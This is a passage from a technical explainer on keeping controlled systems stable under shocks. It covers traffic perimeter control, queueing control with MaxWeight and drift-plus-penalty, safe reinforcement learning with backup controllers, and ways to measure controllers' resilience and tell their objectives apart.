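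### Why letting every car in can empty the roads more slowly

Traffic engineers use a curve called the macroscopic fundamental diagram to relate the number of vehicles across a district to the rate at which they complete trips. When there are few vehicles, each additional one raises the rate. Past a critical number, vehicles obstruct each other and the rate falls, reaching zero at gridlock.

Suppose a district can hold 10,000 vehicles, and with n inside it completes n(10,000 − n)/250,000 trips per minute.

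| Vehicles in the district | Trips completed per minute |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 84 |
| 4,500 | 99 |
| 5,000 | 100 |
| 7,000 | 84 |
| 9,000 | 36 |

If 84 vehicles normally arrive per minute, the district settles at 3,000 vehicles. When arrivals jump to 184 per minute, it holds about 6,500 after 40 minutes and recovers if the surge ends then. If the surge lasts 60 minutes, the district holds almost 8,800 vehicles and completes only 43 trips per minute. Vehicles then keep entering faster than they leave even after arrivals return to normal, and gridlock follows about 21 minutes later. At normal demand, the district cannot recover on its own once it holds more than 7,000 vehicles, which is the kind of lasting failure described for overloaded servers.

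Perimeter control prevents this by using traffic signals at the district's edge to hold vehicles back. If the signals keep the number of vehicles inside at or below 5,000, the district keeps completing 100 trips per minute. At the end of the 60-minute surge, about 3,200 vehicles are waiting outside, and the queue takes a little over three hours to clear. Those drivers lose time, but without the signals, traffic in the district would stop completely.

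The curve is almost flat near its peak, so keeping a reserve reduces output very little. Limiting the district to 4,500 vehicles instead of 5,000 lowers its maximum output by only 1% but increases the distance to the 7,000-vehicle threshold by a quarter.

### The ETH Zurich traffic experiment

In *Antifragile perimeter control*, Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to keep such a margin. Their simulated city has a centre and a surrounding region, each with its own curve. Every three minutes, the controller sets the share of waiting traffic, from 10% to 90%, that may cross the boundary in each direction. A simulated rush hour lasts three hours.

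They changed an existing reinforcement-learning controller in three main ways:

- It observes how quickly the number of vehicles is changing, and how quickly that change is itself speeding up or slowing down. It also observes trip completions.
- An extra reward lowers the number of vehicles at which the total reward peaks and penalises a rapid approach to the critical number.
- A penalty discourages large swings in the signals from one step to the next.

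The original controller, used as the baseline, received a reward only for completed trips. Both learned controllers used a discount factor of 0.9, which gave them the same effective horizon of 30 minutes, so the comparison does not test the effect of horizon length.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment 25 times. Each run had 50 episodes of normal traffic, followed by 25 episodes in which the disruption grew steadily. They tested the controller on each new level of disruption before training on it. The controller had already trained on a slightly milder version of nearly every disruption, so the experiment is a better test of gradual worsening than of a sudden large shock.

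The disruption was either extra demand in the centre of up to 12,000 vehicles (about a third of normal demand) or a loss of up to 30% of the capacity there. The main measure was the total time vehicles spent in the network. The table shows the reduction in this time relative to the baseline at the largest disruption. The model-based controller uses traffic-flow equations to plan ten steps ahead, and in the capacity test it also estimates how much capacity the centre has lost.

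| Largest disruption | Model-based controller | New learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demand | 13.0% | 27.6% |
| Lost capacity | 31.6% | 41.9% |

The largest gain, 41.9%, was over a baseline that had let the network reach gridlock. Compared with the model-based controller, the new one reduced total time by about 17% in the demand test and 15% in the capacity test. When the size of the disruption also varied randomly, the final gains over the baseline were 22.6% and 28.1%. When the controller used only measurements that a real city could collect, the gains were 8.4% and 25.8% over a baseline with similar limits.

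The reward for keeping a margin may contribute little to the gains. When Sun and colleagues set its weight to zero in the capacity test, total time rose by only 3%, about a twentieth of the new controller's advantage over the baseline. Too strong a reward can do more harm than none, since multiplying the chosen weight by 100 raised total time by 26%.

Better information probably explains more of the difference. The baseline's inputs included traffic demand, and its signals followed demand closely, so it reopened the boundary as the peak passed even though the centre was still too full. The new controller kept the boundary nearly closed for longer because it responded to the number of vehicles inside and how that number was changing.

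Continued learning also mattered. With a quarter of the chosen learning rate, the new controller's total time under the largest demand disruption more than doubled, making it worse than the baseline. With four times the chosen rate, it sometimes did slightly better and sometimes failed to train. Anyone who freezes the controller's policy after training should therefore not expect the reported gains.

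After the 50 normal episodes, both learned controllers performed about as well as the model-based one. Sun and colleagues do not separately report the number of trips completed in calm traffic, so we cannot calculate how much the margin reduced it. The margin may not have reduced it at all, because the baseline let the centre exceed its critical number even without a disruption. Staying closer to the peak of the curve can improve performance in calm traffic and also leave more room for a shock.

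### Fast prices and slow orders

Some supply-chain decisions take much longer than others to have an effect. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) studies a used-car dealer who orders stock at the start of each period and sets a price for each customer who arrives. The order determines how many cars the dealer can sell, and the prices determine how many are left for the next period.

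A small example with invented numbers shows why both decisions may need to change. A dealer pays $6,000 per car and sells 200 − 10p cars a month at a price of p thousand dollars. Unsold cars lose all their value at the end of the month. The best plan is to order 70 cars and charge $13,000 each, for a profit of $490,000. A shock could then reduce demand by 40 cars a month at every price, raise the purchase cost to $9,000 per car, or do both at once.

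| Change | Profit if nothing adapts | Profit if only the price adapts | Profit if price and order adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand falls | −$30,000 | $210,000 | $250,000 |
| Purchase cost rises | $280,000 | $280,000 | $302,500 |
| Both | −$240,000 | $0 | $122,500 |

If only one condition changes, the dealer can keep the old order and still earn at least 84% of the best possible profit. If both change, the dealer should order 35 cars instead of 70, and no price can make up for buying 70 expensive cars.

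Cho and colleagues use two learned policies with a shared objective, discounted profit. The profit in period t is

Rₜ = Σₖ rₜ,ₖ − c(xₜ, uₜ),

where rₜ,ₖ is the net reward from customer k, and c is the cost of the order uₜ given the dealer's situation xₜ. The pricing policy updates after a set number of customer interactions, while the ordering policy updates once per period. Both use PPO.

Learning both at once is difficult because each policy changes the conditions under which the other learns. If the pricing policy suddenly sets prices too low, a good order can look like a bad one. Cho and colleagues therefore coordinate the sizes of the two policies' updates. They prove that over T periods the average gap from the best pair of policies shrinks at least as fast as in proportion to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of periods halves the bound. If poor decisions cause steep losses, the bound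 shrinks faster, in proportion to (log T)/T, because mistakes are easier to recognise.

In the case study, adapting prices alone produced much of the gain in normal conditions and when a shock affected only demand or only supply. When demand and supply changed together, the full method earned 9.2% more on average than the best method that adapted only one of the two decisions. Its advantage was 11.8% under a prolonged shock. The gains were clearest during recovery, when the full method sold at higher prices, kept more cars in stock and lost fewer sales.

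The full method also earned the highest average profit without any shocks, so its advantage during shocks did not require lower profit in calm periods. Its profits were also steadier over time, although the objective has no penalty for risk. But every controller in this comparison had profit as its objective, and they differed mainly in how many decisions they could adapt. The study therefore supports adapting slow decisions as well as fast ones, which is different from showing that a dealer should hold extra stock before a shock.

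### Comparing the three domains

| | Power grid | Road traffic | Used cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | N-1 rule against greedy rule | New learned controller against older one | Two adaptive decisions against one |
| Result with shocks | 92.4% of days completed, against 81.8% | 27.6% or 41.9% less time in traffic | 9.2% or 11.8% more profit |
| Result without shocks | 100% of days completed, against 99.7% | Similar to model-based control | Highest average profit |

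In each of these comparisons, the controller that handled shocks better did not do measurably worse in calm conditions. This does not hold for every reserve. Rearranging a grid costs almost nothing, the traffic curve is flat near its peak, and the car dealer gained from better adaptation. In the reserve example, where spare capacity reduces output by 20%, the outcome depends much more on how often shocks occur. The grid survey did find large losses in calm conditions, both after training with attacks and when the greedy controller could use only nine robust actions.

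The grid comparison by de Jong and colleagues gives the clearest evidence for preparation, because both controllers followed the same rule once an outage began. However, its controllers were hand-written. The traffic and used-car studies trained their controllers, but in addition to the response to shocks, they changed the available information or the number of decisions that could adapt. None of the three studies varied only the discount factor or only the degree of risk aversion.

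All of these results come from simulations. De Jong's controllers could test each action in the same simulator that later scored them, using forecasts of supply and demand for the next step. The traffic study treated each region as a single pool of vehicles and assumed perfect sensors, so it could not show a queue at the boundary blocking a nearby junction. On a real grid or road network, errors in the model could make the actual margin smaller than the controller calculates.

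## How can a controller be built to keep the system stable without giving up much throughput?

The controllers in those simulations kept a margin through hand-written rules or adjusted rewards. In a more systematic approach from queueing theory, the controller scores the backlog and chooses actions that lower the score. Adding a penalty for lost output lets the operator decide how much throughput to give up for shorter queues.

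### Lyapunov drift and the MaxWeight rule

For a set of queues with lengths Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the usual Lyapunov function is

L(Q) = ½(Q₁² + Q₂² + …).

Squaring gives long queues extra weight, so ten jobs in one queue score 50, but the same ten split evenly between two queues score 25. Random arrivals prevent L from falling at every step, so theorists study its **drift** Δ, the expected change in L over one step, given the current queue lengths.

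*A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization* (2014) derives a bound on the drift by squaring the equation for a queue's next length. If queue i receives λᵢ jobs per step on average and the controller offers it sᵢ units of service, then

Δ ≤ B + Σ Qᵢ(λᵢ − E[sᵢ]),

where the constant B covers the random variation in arrivals and service. Suppose there is enough capacity to serve every queue at a rate ε above its arrival rate. A controller that minimises the bound then achieves Δ ≤ B − εΣQᵢ. The drift is negative whenever the total backlog exceeds B/ε, and the long-run average backlog is at most B/ε.

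The controller can influence only the service term, so it should make ΣQᵢsᵢ as large as possible. This is the MaxWeight rule, which Tassiulas and Ephremides introduced in 1990. A server choosing between queues serves the one with the largest product of queue length and service rate. The rule does not require the arrival rates.

Serving the fastest job can give a very different result. Suppose server 1 can finish one A job or two B jobs per unit of time, while server 2 handles only B jobs, at one per unit of time. On average, 0.8 A jobs and 1.2 B jobs arrive per unit of time. If server 1 spends 15% of its time on B jobs and the rest on A jobs, the two servers together can finish 0.85 A jobs and 1.3 B jobs per unit of time, slightly more than arrive.

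If server 1 always serves the faster B jobs first, it clears them so quickly that server 2 is idle a third of the time. With exponentially distributed service times, server 1 has only 73% of its time left for A jobs, which need 80%, so their queue grows without limit. Under MaxWeight, server 1 serves A jobs when there are more than twice as many of them as B jobs, such as when 30 A jobs and 10 B jobs are waiting. As the A queue grows, server 1 leaves more B jobs to server 2, which is then rarely idle.

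Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, simulated a similar network to compare MaxWeight with the cμ rule, which ranks queues by service rate times the cost of keeping a job waiting and ignores queue length. The average waiting cost was 183.5 under the cμ rule and 44.4 under MaxWeight. By the calculation above, the cμ rule leaves 28% of the shared server's time for a queue that needs 38%, so its average waiting cost would have been even higher in a longer test. In a network of 27 queues, however, MaxWeight's average waiting cost was 9% higher than the cμ rule's.

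When jobs move from one queue to another, as in the exit-first network, the controller should also subtract the length of the next queue. This version, called back-pressure, stops a station from sending jobs quickly to a queue that is already long.

### Drift-plus-penalty control

MaxWeight considers only the backlog. Drift-plus-penalty control adds a penalty for anything else the operator wants to avoid, such as energy use or rejected jobs. At each step, it chooses the action that minimises

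V × penalty + Σ Qᵢ(jobs added to queue i − service given to queue i).

The parameter V sets how much weight the controller gives the penalty relative to backlog. When V = 0, the controller reduces to MaxWeight or back-pressure, according to *Achieving Utility-Delay-Reliability Tradeoff in Stochastic Network Optimization with Finite Buffers* (2015).

Let p* be the lowest average penalty that any stabilising controller can achieve. Some rule that ignores queue lengths can achieve p* while serving every queue at least as fast as jobs arrive. Drift-plus-penalty minimises the bound, so it does at least as well as that rule:

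Δ + V E[penalty] ≤ B + Vp*.

The average penalty over many steps is at most p* + B/V. If some rule can serve each queue at a rate ε above its arrival rate, the average backlog is at most (B + VR)/ε, where R is the range of possible penalties. Raising V therefore reduces the possible loss of reward in proportion to 1/V, but the bound on the backlog grows linearly with V.

Suppose a server receives an average of 100 requests a second and can finish 100 a second on average. Each rejected request incurs a penalty of 1. Accepting a request adds the queue length Q to the expression above and rejecting it adds V, so the controller accepts requests while the queue is shorter than V. With random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, every queue length from 0 to V is equally likely in the long run.

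| V | Requests served per second | Average number in the system | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 4.5 | 0.05 seconds |
| 99 | 99 | 49.5 | 0.5 seconds |

Raising V from 9 to 99 cuts lost throughput from 10% to 1% but makes requests take ten times as long. Without a limit, the queue would be unstable.

The same rule could have prevented the retry storm. At V = 99, the controller rejects requests only when the queue is long, so at the normal load of 90 requests a second it would reject about three in a million and give up almost no throughput. During the surge to 150 requests a second it would reject about a third, but the accepted ones would wait about a second, well within the 10-second timeout. This assumes that rejecting a request takes almost no work.

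The controller also needs time to settle. In general, the known guarantees for getting within ε of the best average penalty require a backlog of order 1/ε and a settling time of order 1/ε². For a single wireless link under certain assumptions, Neely (2014), in *Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs*, reduced the backlog to order log(1/ε) and the settling time to order log(1/ε)/ε. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the settling time falls from 10,000 steps to about 460. No algorithm can settle faster than order 1/ε in every case, because an early mistake takes that long to average out. After a shock that changes the arrival or service rates, the controller has to settle again.

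### Guarantees over a limited time

Long-run averages are a poor guide to the first thousand steps after a change. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (Liu, Tan and Xu, 2025) derives bounds for any number of steps T. It proves that, in the worst case, the expected backlog under any scheduling rule grows at least in proportion to √T until it levels off at order 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load.

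MaxWeight can do worse than this limit because it may assign more service than a queue can use. Suppose a server can divide its time between two queues, and in one step can finish either 14 jobs from queue 1 or one from queue 2. If one job is waiting in queue 1 and five in queue 2, MaxWeight multiplies each queue's length by its service rate, gets 14 and 5, and spends the whole step on queue 1, finishing one job. An alternative, LyapOpt, minimises the sum of the squared queue lengths that would remain after service. It spends about 5% of the step on queue 1 and the rest on queue 2, completing about 1.7 jobs' worth of work.

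In a similar example with fixed arrivals, their formulas give at least 19 waiting jobs under MaxWeight after 225 steps, but fewer than two under LyapOpt. MaxWeight's backlog eventually levels off too. For each number of queues from two to eight, they also simulated 2,000 sets of arrival rates at the limit of capacity. After 1,000 steps, LyapOpt had a shorter average backlog than MaxWeight in 63% of cases with two queues and in at least 97% with three or more.

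These bounds allow arrival rates and capacity to change abruptly, but average arrivals must stay within capacity at every step, so the bounds do not cover a surge that temporarily overloads the system. In the web service example, a jump from 700 to 900 requests a second meets this condition if the operator has kept nine servers running, two of them in reserve, but not if only seven are running.

An earlier paper, *Universal Scheduling for Networks with Arbitrary Traffic, Channels, and Mobility* (Neely, 2010), does cover overload. Its algorithm requires no assumptions about the probabilities of traffic bursts or link failures. It can come arbitrarily close to the performance of an ideal controller that is given the next T steps in advance, but getting closer increases the worst-case backlog. The ideal controller is a limited standard for preparedness because it may also start too late if a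 reserve takes longer than T steps to build.

### Adding a stability cost to training

Pavse and colleagues found that standard online training often fails to discover a stable rule, although a learner could in principle find one by minimising average queue length. They trained a version of PPO that minimises average cost, starting from a random policy and never resetting the system. In their simplest test, a server chooses between two queues, and serving an empty one while jobs wait in the other is a mistake.

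They give two reasons for the failure. First, randomness hides the effect of each action. A new job may arrive just after the controller serves the right queue, and the backlog may stay the same after it serves an empty one. Second, as with Q-learning, the growing backlog keeps producing new states, so a neural network trained on queues of 10 jobs soon has to make estimates for queues of 10,000. These estimates are unreliable and lead to more mistakes.

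Their method, STOP, adds the change in a Lyapunov function ℓ to the ordinary cost c:

training cost = c + ℓ(next state) − ℓ(current state).

If ℓ is the sum of squared queue lengths, a queue that grows from 100 jobs to 101 adds 201 to the cost, while one that grows from 1 to 2 adds 3. Without the extra term, one more job in a queue of 100 raises the cost by only 1%. At the start of training, the extra term raised the estimated disadvantage of serving an empty queue from 0.09 to 0.25 on a normalised scale.

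The extra term need not change which policy is best. Over T steps, the changes in ℓ add up to its final value minus its starting value. If the system is stable and ℓ does not grow too quickly, this total divided by T approaches zero as T grows, so the policy's long-run average performance is the same as before. The term also cannot make an unstable policy look better. In theory, it therefore helps training without reducing long-run performance.

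STOP also compresses the queue lengths that the network receives. A logarithmic version replaces length x with log(x + 1), so 10 becomes 2.4 and 10,000 becomes 9.2. The cost still uses the original lengths.

Pavse and colleagues tested STOP on six queueing problems and a traffic simulation. Plain PPO was unstable in every experiment. In the simplest test, about 40% of PPO's actions served an empty queue, while STOP soon avoided this mistake. After 100,000 steps, there was a 95% probability that the total backlog under STOP was at most 20 jobs. STOP matched or beat MaxWeight on four of the six queueing problems, although MaxWeight was given the service rates and STOP was not. In one problem with very high load, every method was unstable.

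In STOP, compression alone did not stabilise the system, and the stability cost performed much worse without compression. Cubing queue lengths in ℓ worked reasonably well throughout, while raising them to the fifth power made the costs so variable that learning often suffered. Arrival and service rates stayed fixed during each run, so these tests show that STOP can learn to control a steady system but don't show whether it can handle shocks.

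Wang and colleagues use a stricter safeguard, in which the learned policy controls the network while the total backlog is at most a threshold H, and back-pressure takes over above H. They prove that the average cost stays finite for every learned policy used this way if every server's load is below 1 and the controller knows the service rates. Training makes a small random change to the neural network and keeps the change if the measured average cost falls, so it does not need to estimate the value of states the system has never visited.

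In the 27-queue network, the better version of their method reduced the average cost to 69.3, compared with 71.1 for PPO and 77.5 for MaxWeight. They ran these experiments without the threshold H because the initial policies, trained to imitate a MaxWeight-like rule, were already stable. The results therefore do not show how much the safeguard reduces performance. As with V, the choice of H matters, since a high value gives the learned policy more freedom but lets the backlog grow further before back-pressure takes over.

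*A neural drift-plus-penalty algorithm for network power allocation and routing* (2025) keeps V in a learned controller. The controller can use a more flexible function of the backlog, but this can increase the constant B, which loosens the bounds on both drift and penalty.

### Run-time assurance

Wang and colleagues' safeguard is a form of **run-time assurance**, in which a simple controller with known properties takes over when the learned one is about to let the system leave a safe region. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues tested this in *Learning When to Act* (2026) on a simulated pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and two models of a drone. The learned controller chose both an action and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computation and communication but leave more time for the system to drift.

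Before each action, the assurance layer uses a simplified model to predict a critical quantity, such as the pole's angle, at the end of the interval. If the prediction exceeds a limit, the backup controller acts instead and uses the shortest interval. The limit is low enough that the motors can still supply the correction the backup needs.

In the scalar example x′ = 2x + u, suppose the backup is the optimal undiscounted controller, u = −1.62x, and the limit on the deviation is 2. If the deviation is 1.2 and the learned controller outputs u = −0.3, the predicted deviation is 2.1, which is above the limit. The backup therefore takes over with u = −1.94 and reduces the deviation to 0.46. The stability certificate is the Lyapunov function Px², which falls whenever the backup acts.

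Haroon and colleagues' certificate applies only near a known equilibrium, a state where the system can remain at rest. Near it, a linear model is accurate and engineers can calculate a suitable backup. A service cluster has no such equilibrium, so it needs a certificate based on returning to moderate queue lengths.

On the pendulum, the cart and the simpler drone, the learned controller's average intervals were 1.45 to 3.51 times as long as those of a classical method that also adjusts its timing. Removing the assurance layer shortened the intervals by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, so the layer may have helped the controller learn to take longer intervals instead of making it more cautious. Replacing the layer with an adjustable penalty led to limit violations in up to 35% of steps. However, longer intervals also meant looser control, and the cart's accumulated deviation in position was about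 25 times as large as under the classical method.

### When a shock changes the dynamics

A certificate is a proof about a model, and a shock can make that model wrong. Suppose a shock in the scalar example raises the growth factor from 2 to a. The backup controller then multiplies the deviation by a − 1.62 at each step, so it restores stability only if a is below 2.62. At a = 3, the deviation grows by 38% per step even though the assurance layer calculates that it is shrinking.

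The prediction can also be wrong while the backup still works. At a = 2.5, a deviation of 1.2 and an action of −0.5 lead to a deviation of 2.5, but the old model predicts 1.9, so the backup does not take over. To keep the deviation below 2, the takeover limit has to be 1.4. In general, the takeover limit must be lower than the allowed deviation by the largest prediction error plus the largest outside push.

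Haroon and colleagues tested such errors by changing the mass of each system by up to 30% without updating the safeguard. The learned controller remained stable. With a 30% lighter cart, its average interval fell by 37% and the backup acted in about 14% of steps. The classical method failed on the lighter pendulum and cart. On the more complex drone, the certificate did not hold even for the normal mass, because the backup is unstable at its shortest interval according to the linear model. The learned controller still passed every drone test without needing the backup, but this does not guarantee stability under other conditions.

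MaxWeight uses service rates but not arrival rates, so it is less sensitive to changes in demand. If each estimated service rate is within 10% of the true rate, the chosen action provides at least 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of the best possible ΣQᵢsᵢ, so the system is stable at any load below 82% of capacity. *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization* (2010) proves that drift-plus-penalty also tolerates decisions that miss the minimum by a fixed amount C, which raises the bound on the penalty gap from B/V to (B + C)/V. Errors in service rates are more serious than this fixed error because their effect grows with queue length.

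| Method | Information needed after a shock | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| MaxWeight | Queue lengths and current service rates | Spare capacity to cover errors in the rates |
| Drift-plus-penalty | The same, plus current penalties | V low enough to keep the backlog below any threshold for lasting failure |
| STOP | New experience, unless training included similar shocks | Load below capacity |
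| Back-pressure above H | Queue lengths and current service rates | Load below 1 at every server, and H below any threshold for lasting failure |
| Run-time assurance | A new model and backup if the old backup no longer stabilises the system | A takeover limit lowered by the largest prediction error and outside push |

If the controller cannot reject work, V or H must also leave room in the queue for the surge. In the retry storm, requests started to time out when the queue reached 1,000. A surge that exceeds capacity by 50 requests a second for 10 seconds adds 500, so the queue must be no longer than 500 when the surge begins.

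A Lyapunov function based only on queue lengths can also fail to show that a system has no reserve. In the reserve example, a system at full load may have no backlog until a shock stops it, so neither a stability penalty nor a backup controller would react in time. The designer has to include the missing reserve in the score, as the traffic controller's extra reward included the number of vehicles. A risk-averse objective may also favour a reserve, but it does not by itself limit the backlog.

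## How can an evaluator tell greedy, farsighted and risk-averse controllers apart?

To tell greedy, farsighted and risk-averse controllers apart, an evaluator has to vary the shocks and find out when each controller's choice changes. Scores from calm periods do not identify a controller's objective. In the reserve example at p = 0.005, greedy and farsighted controllers both run at full load, so their records are the same however long the test lasts. A risk-averse controller that holds the reserve scores lowest, even if the operator cannot tolerate an outage.

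### Finding the switch point

The evaluator can train a new controller at each of several shock probabilities p, or train one controller across the whole range with p included in its observations. The lowest p at which a controller holds the reserve is its switch point. The switch point is 0.0125 for the farsighted controller and about 0.032 for one with γ = 0.9.

A controller that maximises the average of the worst 5% of 50-step runs switches to the reserve at a much lower shock probability p. Without a shock, full load yields 100 more per run than the reserve, so the controller chooses full load as long as the worst 5% of runs lose less than 100 on average to shocks. Summing the losses from a shock at each possible step gives an expected loss of about 7,900p per run. When p is very small, fewer than 5% of runs lose anything, so the worst 5% contain all the losses and lose 7,900p/0.05 on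 average. This reaches 100 at p ≈ 0.00063, or 0.00064 in the exact calculation.

| Controller | p = 0.0005 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (γ = 0) | Full load | Full load | Full load | Full load |
| γ = 0.9 | Full load | Full load | Full load | Reserve |
| Farsighted | Full load | Full load | Reserve | Reserve |
| 5% CVaR over 50 steps | Full load | Reserve | Reserve | Reserve |

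An evaluator can tell short-sighted, farsighted and risk-averse controllers apart by training them at p = 0.005 and p = 0.02, provided each has learned the true p. Training them again at p = 0.05 distinguishes γ = 0.9 from γ = 0. Reading the discount factor from the training code cannot replace these tests, because short episodes can make a controller short-sighted even at γ = 1.

### Separating a short horizon from a wrong estimate

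A farsighted controller that underestimates p looks greedy. If its estimate is 40% of the true value, it switches only when the true p reaches 0.031, almost exactly where the γ = 0.9 controller does. The evaluator can tell the two apart by lengthening the outage from 20 steps to 200 and finding the switch point again.

| Controller | Switch point, 20-step outage | Switch point, 200-step outage | Ratio |
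|---|---|---|---|
| Farsighted | 0.0125 | 0.00125 | 10 |
| Farsighted, estimates 40% of true p | 0.031 | 0.0031 | 10 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.0139 | 0.0029 | 4.8 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.1 |
| 5% CVaR over 50 steps | 0.00064 | 0.00041 | 1.6 |

For a farsighted controller, an outage ten times as long does ten times the damage, so the switch point falls tenfold. At γ = 0.9, steps beyond the first 20 or so have little weight, and the extra 180 steps hardly matter. For a risk-neutral controller with γ below 1, the ratio is

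(1 − γ²⁰⁰) / (1 − γ²⁰).

An error that multiplies every estimate of p by the same factor also scales both switch points equally, so it cancels out of the ratio. In practice, the error may not stay proportional. Near the new switch point, shocks are ten times rarer, so a learner needs about ten times as much experience to estimate their frequency equally well. Training episodes must also be much longer than 200 steps. The CVaR controller's ratio is low because its 50-step run ends before the longer outage does.

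The longer outage also separates the farsighted controller from the nested CVaR controller with γ = 0.5. Both have a switch point of 0.0125 when outages last 20 steps, but a 200-step outage lowers the farsighted controller's switch point to 0.00125 and leaves the nested controller's unchanged.

A low switch point is ambiguous too, because a risk-neutral controller that overestimates p also holds the reserve too early. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can remove the reserve and offer a choice between full load and overdrive, the gamble with the same shock risk but a higher average reward. A risk-neutral controller prefers overdrive whatever its estimate of p. The CVaR controller chooses full load, because with shocks switched off, the worst 5% of 50-step runs in overdrive average about 440, while full load always earns 500.

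### What a fixed policy can still reveal

Many evaluators receive a finished controller and cannot retrain it. If the controller's observations include neither p nor the outage length, and it keeps no record of past shocks, it makes the same choice in every version of the test, so it has no switch point.

An evaluator who knows the shock frequency in training can still use the choice to rule out some explanations. A controller that holds the reserve after training at p = 0.005 cannot be both risk-neutral and well informed, because no discount factor gives a switch point below 0.0125. One that runs at full load after training at p = 0.02 is not a well-informed farsighted controller. It may have a short horizon or have encountered too few shocks. A controller that runs at full load after training at p = 0.005 could be the greedy or the farsighted one, but not the CVaR controller.

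If a controller has a memory and estimates p from recent experience, an evaluator can find its switch point without retraining by supplying histories with different shock rates. The evaluator can also test how any fixed policy responds to the states it observes, by starting it with a depleted reserve or a long queue and recording whether it rebuilds the reserve or first uses the recovered capacity for more output. Finally, the evaluator can impose shocks and measure the damage, which matters to the operator whatever objective produced the policy.

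### Measuring damage and recovery

Two controllers run the reserve example for 200 steps, with one shock after step 100. One always runs at full load and the other always holds the reserve.

| Measure | Full load | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output per step | 9 | 8 |
| Depth: largest drop below the level before the shock | 10 | 0 |
| Duration: steps spent below that level | 20 | 0 |
| Time to recover: steps from the shock until output returns and stays normal | 20 | 0 |
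| Reserve held just before the shock, in output given up per step | 0 | 2 |
| Survival time, if the operator counts any outage as a failure | 100 | 200 |

Full load ranks first on the mean, while the reserve ranks first on the recovery measures. The recovery measures begin at the shock, so they leave out the output given up earlier to hold the reserve. The mean includes that output but does not show that the output lost to the shock all fell in one stretch of 20 steps. A second shock would bring both totals to 1,600, and a third would put the reserve ahead on the mean as well.

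The reference level can also reverse a ranking. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, define the resilience loss as the area between a reference curve P_R(t), the performance without a disruption, and the actual curve P(t):

RL = ∫ [P_R(t) − P(t)] dt.

Overall resilience is the ratio ∫P(t)dt / ∫P_R(t)dt, with both integrals running from the shock to full recovery. If the reference is each controller's own calm output, the full-load controller loses 200 and the reserve controller loses nothing. If the reference is 10 per step for both controllers, measured over all 200 steps, the full-load controller still loses 200 but the reserve controller loses 400. Comparing controllers only with their own earlier output can therefore give a perfect score to one that was always slow.

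The boundaries of the measurement window matter just as much. The full-load controller's resilience ratio is 0 if the evaluator measures from the shock to the end of the outage, but 0.8 if the window continues to step 200. Strzoda and colleagues warn that such figures depend on the analyst when boundaries are drawn by hand, and they trained classifiers to place the boundaries automatically. On simulated wireless networks that lost up to three of their four transmitters, the classifiers scored above 97% for normal and degraded operation on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The best score for recovery was only 74%, mostly because the classifiers mistook recovery for continuing degradation. Even so, the best models' errors in total loss and overall resilience were below 1% on those networks, and between about 2% and 10% on a simulated airport that they had not trained on.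 A mislabelled step affects total loss less than it affects recovery time, because the label does not change how much output the system lost in that step.

When shocks overlap or their start times are unknown, an evaluator can use measures that don't depend on when each shock starts or ends. *RESMETRIC* (2025) uses the area under the performance curve and the total time below a threshold. The evaluator needs to justify the threshold, because it can change which controller ranks higher. In the example above, the full-load controller spends 20 steps below an output of 9, while the reserve controller spends all 200 steps below it. With a threshold of 7, the full-load controller still spends 20 steps below it, but the reserve controller spends none.

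Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, applied similar measures to a learned power-grid controller. They altered the measurements it received but not the grid. Degradation lasts from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and restoration lasts from there to the highest later reward. In one example, these took about 190 and 110 steps respectively. This definition can overstate recovery time, because a longer record may contain a still higher reward long after the system has returned to normal.

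Their results also show why survival time should be reported with the recovery measures. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning reduced the controller's survival to less than 30% of its undisturbed length. Yet the loss area per 1,000 steps was 109 under this attack, lower than the 146 under one setting of random measurement errors that left survival above 90%. A blackout ends the run, so the loss area probably misses most of the damage.

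Some measures cover only part of a recovery. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compares a controller's tracking error before a disturbance with its error after recovery. Both controllers in the example recover perfectly by that standard, because it leaves out the outage. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) adds a recovery cost, the extra work needed to restore acceptable operation relative to the normal work remaining. If two cluster controllers clear a backlog equally fast, one by reordering jobs and the other by starting fifty servers, only this kind of measure tells them apart.

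The skewness of losses, E[(L − μ)³]/σ³, measures the asymmetry of their distribution, where L is the loss in a run and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. If a run loses a fixed amount with probability q and otherwise nothing, the skewness is (1 − 2q)/√(q(1 − q)), which is 0 at q = 0.5, 1.5 at q = 0.2 and 9.8 at q = 0.01. A high value is typical of a controller that gives up its reserve for small, regular gains. The amount lost cancels out of the formula, so an evaluator also needs a measure of the size of losses. Skewness also cannot reveal the risk if the record contains no shocks.

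### Reliability across repeated runs

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard set of measures for how much results vary over time within a training run, between training runs, and between repeated runs of a finished policy. For each kind of variation, it measured the spread, usually as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the risk, as the CVaR. For long-term risk during training, it applied CVaR to the drawdown, the fall from the highest score so far. If scores go from 80 to 70 to 60, each drop is 10 but the drawdown reaches 20.

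One study tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task and 30 runs of each finished policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but were relatively unreliable after training. SAC was more reliable than TD3 during training, although their median performance was similar.

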